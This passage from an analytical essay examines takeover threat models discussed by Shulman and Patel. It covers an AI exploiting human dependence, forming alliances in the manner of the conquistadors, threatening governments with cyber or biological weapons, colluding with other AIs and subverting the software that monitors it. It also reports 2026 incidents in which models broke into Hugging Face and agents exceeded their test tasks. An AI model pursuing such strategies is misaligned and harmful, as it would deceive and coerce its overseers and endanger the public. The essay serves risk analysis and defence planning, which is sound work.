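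While the AI needs the host country's power stations and technicians, the host can punish a broken promise by cutting off the electricity. This dependence makes the AI's early promises more believable. But the host is building robot factories for the AI, and once those factories can maintain themselves, the host has no leverage left. A cautious government might keep control of the power supply and hand over factories slowly. The AI would then have to stay dependent for longer or find a less careful partner.

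An AI might also keep its word because it cares about honesty, though one that had deceived its developers would have trouble proving that. It might want a good reputation with the states it was still bargaining with, but this motive would disappear when the last of them gave in. Researchers might also learn to read an AI's intentions directly. Shulman had some hope for such lie detectors but warned that they are software, which a hostile AI could corrupt. A host government would have to run them on computers the AI had never touched.

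None of this guarantees that leaders would refuse. Patel himself gave the example of Lyndon Johnson, who for decades persuaded racist southern politicians that he was their ally. They promoted and funded him, and as president he did the opposite of what they expected. Leaders might also be choosing under threat to their own lives or their country.

### Fewer allies and the conquistadors

Shulman said that the more an AI could strengthen its allies, the fewer of them it would need. He recalled that in the opening battles of the Iraq wars, American forces inflicted something like 100 casualties for each one they suffered, largely because their weapons were better aimed. AI could fairly quickly improve its allies' targeting and analysis of sensor data without giving them new weapons. Those allies might soon be too dangerous to attack, which would give them time to build new industry. But while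 this would reduce the number of soldiers an AI needs, it would still need as many miners and electricians, and a small ally with an excellent army would still need a supply of chips.

Shulman compared an AI takeover to the Spanish conquest of Mexico, in which most of the fighters who overthrew the Aztec empire were local people who resented it. The Spaniards later subjugated these allies as well. He credited the analogy to Daniel Kokotajlo, an OpenAI employee who had argued in 2020 that a small force can sometimes conquer a large region with only modest advantages in technology and cunning. His examples were Hernán Cortés in Mexico, Francisco Pizarro in Peru and Afonso de Albuquerque, who seized key ports around the Indian Ocean for Portugal. Kokotajlo suggested picturing a war between people with AI advisers and people without them, after which the advisers turn out to be in charge.

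Critics replied that the conquests succeeded mainly because of disease. Before Pizarro's conquest, smallpox killed the Inca emperor and his heir, and their deaths set off a civil war. Smallpox also devastated the Aztec capital before Cortés finally took it. Europeans did not conquer most of Africa, where people had more immunity to Old World diseases, until the late nineteenth century. Kokotajlo answered that disease had not helped the Portuguese, who captured the city-state of Malacca from a much larger army. The critics reasonably objected that taking ports was a much smaller feat than conquering empires. Kokotajlo later read several histories and became more confident in his argument. He concluded that Cortés had controlled Mexico for months before smallpox arrived, and that the disease also killed many of Cortés's allies.

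Historians complicate both accounts. Matthew Restall emphasises the Indigenous allies who did much of the fighting, and notes that large areas stayed outside Spanish control for generations. The military historian Bret Devereaux thinks the gap in military technology was enormous, since horses, steel and disciplined formations would have given even a Roman legion many of the same advantages. If he is right, the conquests are poor evidence that a slight edge is enough.

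For the dependence objection, however, the alliances matter more than the weapons. Cortés's men were far from home and relied on local people for food and for most of their army. The people of Tlaxcala could have destroyed the Spanish, but they hated the Aztecs and helped the Spanish instead. This is a better parallel than the German conquest of the Netherlands, because the invaders needed the people they later ruled. It is still imperfect, because Spanish soldiers could live off the land, while an AI needs electricity to run. The Incas also knew nothing of what had happened in Mexico, whereas Pizarro had talked to Cortés. Modern governments know about both conquests and have heard years of warnings about AI.

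### Ruling people who resist

Patel pointed out that better technology does not always win. The Taliban fought the United States with decades-old rifles, the Vietcong were also poorly equipped, and both outlasted it. Shulman replied that American forces could destroy any fixed position in those wars, but could not easily suppress a scattered insurgency while respecting ethical and legal limits and protecting their reputation. An AI might ignore such limits. It could also watch everybody, since billions of smartphones already have cameras and microphones and it would have enough copies of itself to review the recordings. Once an AI controlled a territory that closely, Shulman said, rebellion would not work, and people would have had to stop the AI much earlier.

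This answer assumes that the AI has already won the conventional war and can punish everyone it catches. During an early takeover, soldiers and police would have to do much of the punishing, and they could refuse orders too. The AI would also depend on the power stations of the people it was watching, whereas the Americans in Afghanistan did not depend on Afghan power stations. A technician could do damage by working slowly or making a bad repair on purpose, and this would be hard to tell from an honest mistake.

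Patel also said that conquerors in colonial wars often spare a population because its work is a large part of what makes the territory valuable. He thought this would not restrain an AI, but it would restrain one that still needed workers. Such an AI could punish individual rebels to deter others, but it would need to keep most of its skilled people.

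## Cyber and biological capabilities as leverage

An AI that needs workers could threaten them, as well as the governments that might order it switched off. As with online theft, Shulman expected an early takeover attempt to rely more on knowledge than on equipment. He compared this to how AI speeds up its own development. Better software makes every existing chip more useful immediately, while a better chip design helps only with chips that haven't been made yet. Building an army is similarly slow because it requires equipment such as tanks, whereas hacking and biological research depend much more on skill.

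### Losing the software controls

Shulman put the most stress on cybersecurity, because people control AI through computer programs. One program adjusts a model during training according to people's feedback. Others limit what it can do on the internet, check its actions, or examine its internal workings for signs of lying. If an AI gained control of the computers that run these programs, people would lose their check on everything that followed. Shulman reasoned backwards that an AI openly seizing territory must already have done many things its training should have discouraged, so the controls must have failed earlier. He thought people could lose the contest when the controls failed and not find out until much later.

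Developers often have one AI watch another, but Shulman pointed out that this fails if all the AIs want a takeover and act together. As a precedent for hidden control, Patel cited the Turing Award lecture of Ken Thompson, a co-creator of the Unix operating system. Thompson showed that a programmer could hide a secret way into a system where nobody reading its code would find it.

Shulman also thought that a plotting AI would be in an "astonishingly difficult" position before it controlled the software. It would have to do good work whenever people might check, even if they asked it for plans to suppress a robot rebellion. Its training would also reward it for exposing evidence of its own plot. He told Patel that no human conspirators have ever had to work under such conditions, and this was part of why he did not put the odds of a takeover higher.

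Controlling the software would let an AI hide its intentions, but it would not supply electricity or repair anything. People could still destroy the servers, as Shulman acknowledged, but they would not know they had a reason to. Hacking is also an awkward threat for an AI that needs people. An AI that shut down a national grid might cut off its own power, and one that froze the banks would stop the wages of the workers it relied on.

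### A threat on the scale of nuclear war

Shulman thought biological weapons depended less on large industrial plants than any other weapons of mass destruction. The Soviet Union employed about 50,000 people on them and, in his view, achieved fairly little with the technology of its day. He assumed that far more advanced AI would do better. Once an AI had shown that it could kill most people, governments would have to treat it like a nuclear power rather than a criminal. Officials who had planned to destroy its servers would have to decide whether to risk most of their citizens' lives.

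Patel objected that governments should accept losing most of their population rather than lose all power to the AI, since the AI is threatening them in order to take over. Shulman answered that leaders would be choosing between certain death now and an uncertain future. They might hope to catch up with the AI later, or believe its promise to treat them well, which could even be true.

A government that only wants to avoid disaster should attack the servers if attacking is less likely than giving in to lead to mass death or something as bad. Officials who see a 70% chance of such a disaster from attacking and a 50% chance from giving in would give in. Patel's objection amounts to saying that the chance from giving in is close to 100%, in which case they should attack. Shulman replies that they could not know this. They would also have to consider that waiting makes a later attack less likely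 to work, because the AI would use the time to build robots that could sustain it without people.

Shulman said that a biological threat would not be enough to take over everything, but that it would give an AI considerable influence and hold off many of the measures people might otherwise take against it.

### Threats that an AI could afford to carry out

An AI that still needs workers has a problem with threatening to kill them, because carrying out the threat would destroy the AI too. This would happen even if nobody retaliated, unlike in a nuclear standoff between two states, where the attacker is destroyed only if the victim fires back.

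How serious this problem is depends on what the AI demands. In *Arms and Influence* (1966), the economist and nuclear strategist Thomas Schelling distinguished deterrence from compellence. Deterrence uses a threat to stop someone from acting, as when an AI demands "do not shut us down." Compellence uses a threat to make someone act, as when it demands "build us factories." Schelling thought compellence was usually harder because a demand for action needs a deadline, while a deterrent threat can stand indefinitely, and because the side that obeys a demand for action has to give way in public.

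For an AI that depends on people, the difference is even larger. Suppose the AI values its continued operation at 100 and its destruction at 0. If people are already shutting it down, it ends up with 0 whether or not it retaliates. If they have only refused to build a factory, it still has 100, and carrying out its threat would reduce that to 0. Governments therefore have much more reason to believe a threat to retaliate against a shutdown than a threat meant to make them build a factory.

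Governments might suspect that even the first threat was a bluff. A doomed AI would gain nothing by retaliating, even if it had nothing left to lose. To carry out the threat, it would also need copies or accomplices that its enemies could not stop at the same time as they attacked its servers. Still, few governments would want to test the threat.

People could also weaken the AI without shutting it down. Schelling illustrated this kind of tactic with a child who, told not to go into the water, sits on the bank and puts his feet in. A government could let deliveries of new chips run late, then send fewer spare parts, then let some of the best technicians move to other jobs. No single step would give an AI that was still running enough reason to cause a catastrophe, but together they would slowly disable it.

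On the other hand, an AI might have little need to compel anyone. If companies were already building robots and data centres for profit, as they are now, the AI would only have to deter governments from stopping them. It would have to compel people if they realised what they were building and stopped. The self-harm problem therefore protects people much better if they refuse early, before the robots can do their jobs.

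Shulman described two narrower threats that avoid some of the problem. One is a threat to kill individual leaders. An AI with stolen secrets, money and human accomplices might convince a leader that they would die that day unless they cooperated. Killing the leader would not cut off the AI's electricity, but a successor would take over, perhaps a more determined one. This threat is also better suited to preventing action than to forcing it, because a frightened president could refuse to authorise an airstrike but could not build a chip factory alone.

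An AI could also offer protection to anyone who surrendered. Shulman imagined an AI that had both a biological weapon and the means to protect people from it. Individuals and whole states might give in if they saw that those who surrendered lived while others died. This is the most serious answer to the self-harm problem, because the AI could spare the workers it needed. But it would still have to keep tens of millions of them fed and working during a global disaster, and RAND's researchers expected AI's infrastructure to shut down in such a collapse. The offer would become more practical as the AI came to need fewer workers.

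### Whether mutual destruction would deter an AI

Shulman argued that the prospect of mutual destruction might restrain AIs less than it restrains people. He suspected that they would care little about losing individual copies, so it might be enough for them if some copies survived to pursue the same goals. Patel compared them to worker ants, which die readily for a queen who carries their genes.

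This kind of indifference could make an AI more willing to risk losing one data centre while others kept running, even if it had no industrial seed. But after a war that killed everyone, the surviving copies would need machines to rebuild with. Shulman said the AI's aims would be safe only if "the infrastructure to rebuild civilization" survived as well. He thought that once AI had a few working seeds, nothing would stop it from destroying as much as it could of everything else. An AI in an early takeover would almost certainly have no such seed, so Shulman's strongest reason for doubting deterrence applies mainly to later takeovers.

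His argument also assumes that the AI systems act together. He compared rival AI factions to lions with neighbouring territories. A lion that fights one neighbour risks death to remove only one of many rivals, and the other rivals benefit. Divided AI systems would have similar reasons to avoid a ruinous war.

### Whether defences could keep up

Vitalik Buterin, co-founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, argued that such attacks might not work as well as people fear. His *My response to AI 2027* (Buterin, 2025) answers a scenario by Kokotajlo, the writer Scott Alexander and others in which a superhuman AI kills almost everyone with biological weapons in 2030. He objected that the scenario gives the leading AI enormous new powers while everyone else's defences stay roughly the same.

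He proposed countering disease with cleaner indoor air, constant testing for infections and unfamiliar viruses, and treatments that strengthen the immune system. He estimated that better air could cut transmission by a factor of four, early warning to infected people by three, and a modest immune boost by 1.5. Combined, these would cut transmission by a factor of 18. He gave a range of 10 to 20 and said this would stop even measles from spreading, but that is true only towards the top of the range. A person with measles infects about 15 others where nobody is immune. Cutting transmission by a factor of 18 would reduce that to 0.8, so outbreaks would die out, but a factor of 10 would leave it at 1.5, so they would continue to grow.

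Buterin was also more optimistic about defending against hacking than most specialists, as he admitted. He argued that an attacker who alone has an excellent bug-finding AI will find many bugs, but that developers who have one too can find them before releasing the software. Against persuasion, he wanted people, starting with politicians and civil servants, to have a personal AI that was loyal to them and could point out manipulation. He thought these defences could work only if the hostile AI did not control every local security force, could not hack all the defences at once, and did not dominate public information so thoroughly that nobody tried to defend themselves.

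He argued that a high chance of even partial failure would discourage an AI that already had a lot to lose, though he did not promise that people would win. In an early takeover, the defences would matter more for their effect on governments. If they reduced *q* from 70% to 30% in the earlier example, officials who had been ready to give in would do better to attack the servers.

In a comment on the LessWrong copy of the essay, the AI safety researcher Abram Demski wrote that AI would supply all the defensive technology in this scenario, and that the best AI systems would be allied with each other. These systems could fail to produce any defence that threatened their plans, or produce a poor version. In *Vitalik's Response to AI 2027*, Kokotajlo (2025) similarly objected that nobody in the scenario learns how to make an AI loyal to anyone. He expected a hostile AI to fund many impressive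 defence projects but omit the ones that would work.

Tom Davidson, another commenter, suggested that developers ask human experts and the AI separately for the 50 most promising defences, and be suspicious if the AI missed a very good one. Kokotajlo doubted that people would agree on what such an omission meant, since experts already disagree about what AI companies should be doing. But he conceded that the situation would be different if everyone at the company distrusted the AI and wanted the defences built.

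Demski's objection is strongest for software, where an untrustworthy AI might write both the program and the tests, and much weaker for an air filter, which engineers can test with instruments that contain no AI. Kokotajlo feared that a friendly AI six months behind a hostile one would lose. Davidson replied that a six-month delay seemed acceptable because both the defences and the takeover would take years of physical construction, an argument that is stronger the more slowly robots arrive.

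### Cyber capabilities in late 2026

Events since the interview have made Shulman's concern about software more concrete. In July 2026, during a safety test, OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* (2026) reports that the models acted autonomously. OpenAI later said it could have reacted sooner, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026). In a separate test at Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI), AI agents went beyond their task and took sustained action against real people. AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) explains that the institute paused its riskiest cyber tests, restricted internet access and began monitoring tests as they ran.

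Both incidents show that AI can get past the limits its operators intended, but neither shows an attempt to gain power, and each time people found out and responded. OpenAI has since said that its Astra model reached a "critical" cybersecurity threshold, and it initially restricted the model's strongest cyber abilities to trusted testers, according to Axios' *OpenAI gets cautious as Anthropic courts customers ahead of IPOs* (2026).

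Codebreaking would give an AI another source of secrets. In July, Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) described new attacks on a proposed digital signature scheme and on a weakened version of a widely used cipher. Neither attack affected systems in use. On December 5, Anthropic and OpenAI (2026) announced more serious findings. While testing unreleased models, researchers at each company had found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. The companies said there was no immediate threat to the public. They informed the American government and are withholding their methods.

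An AI that discovered such a weakness and told nobody might read messages governments believed were private. In this case, the researchers learned of the weaknesses and warned the government, so the knowledge gave leverage to people and not to the models. That knowledge should also lose value as organisations switch to newer standards, which rest on different mathematics. Anthropic and OpenAI brought their own switch forward by several years, to the first half of 2027. Defenders found the flaws first, which is close to what Buterin hoped for. In a passage Willison (2026) quoted in July, the cryptographer Matthew Green wrote that AI codebreaking could not have come at a better time, because new standards were just being chosen and needed testing. He made an exception for the possibility that AI would break all of them.

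*Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, from the AI Security Institute (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026), finds that many of the properties that let a monitor catch an AI agent doing something undesirable are weakening, some faster than the institute had expected. An AI would therefore have a better chance of preparing a takeover unnoticed, which Shulman's cyber step requires. But a model can be harder to monitor without having taken over the monitoring software or wanting to. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) concludes that the company's models are unlikely to have strong hidden capabilities, though it lists the possibility that they do among the report's limitations.

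### Biological capabilities in late 2026

Current assessments put AI well short of the biological threat that Shulman described. Anthropic judged that its model Claude Fable 5.1 could meaningfully help someone with basic technical training to make a known chemical or biological weapon. It also judged, "with some uncertainty", that the model could not replace the rare experts needed for a novel weapon. MCNAIR reviewed the public evidence for a similar judgment about Claude Mythos 5.1 and noted how heavily it relied on labour-intensive tests by people. SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) found OpenAI's newest model highly capable in biology, but not distinctly more capable than earlier ones.

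Most of these tests measure how much a model helps a person. In September, Anthropic said it had blocked scientists who were using Claude in ways that could support biological weapons development (CBS News, *Anthropic says it disrupted scientists using Claude AI for possible biological weapons*). Such misuse is a serious danger, but the person would hold the weapon and the leverage. An AI acting for itself would need to get the laboratory work done. *Biosecurity Evals in the GPT-6.2 System Card* (Turner, 2026) quotes OpenAI's documentation on an outside test of how much of this work the model could do alone, but the laboratory was simulated and the organisms were harmless stand-ins. In a real laboratory, an AI would for now have to hire or deceive people before it could threaten anyone.
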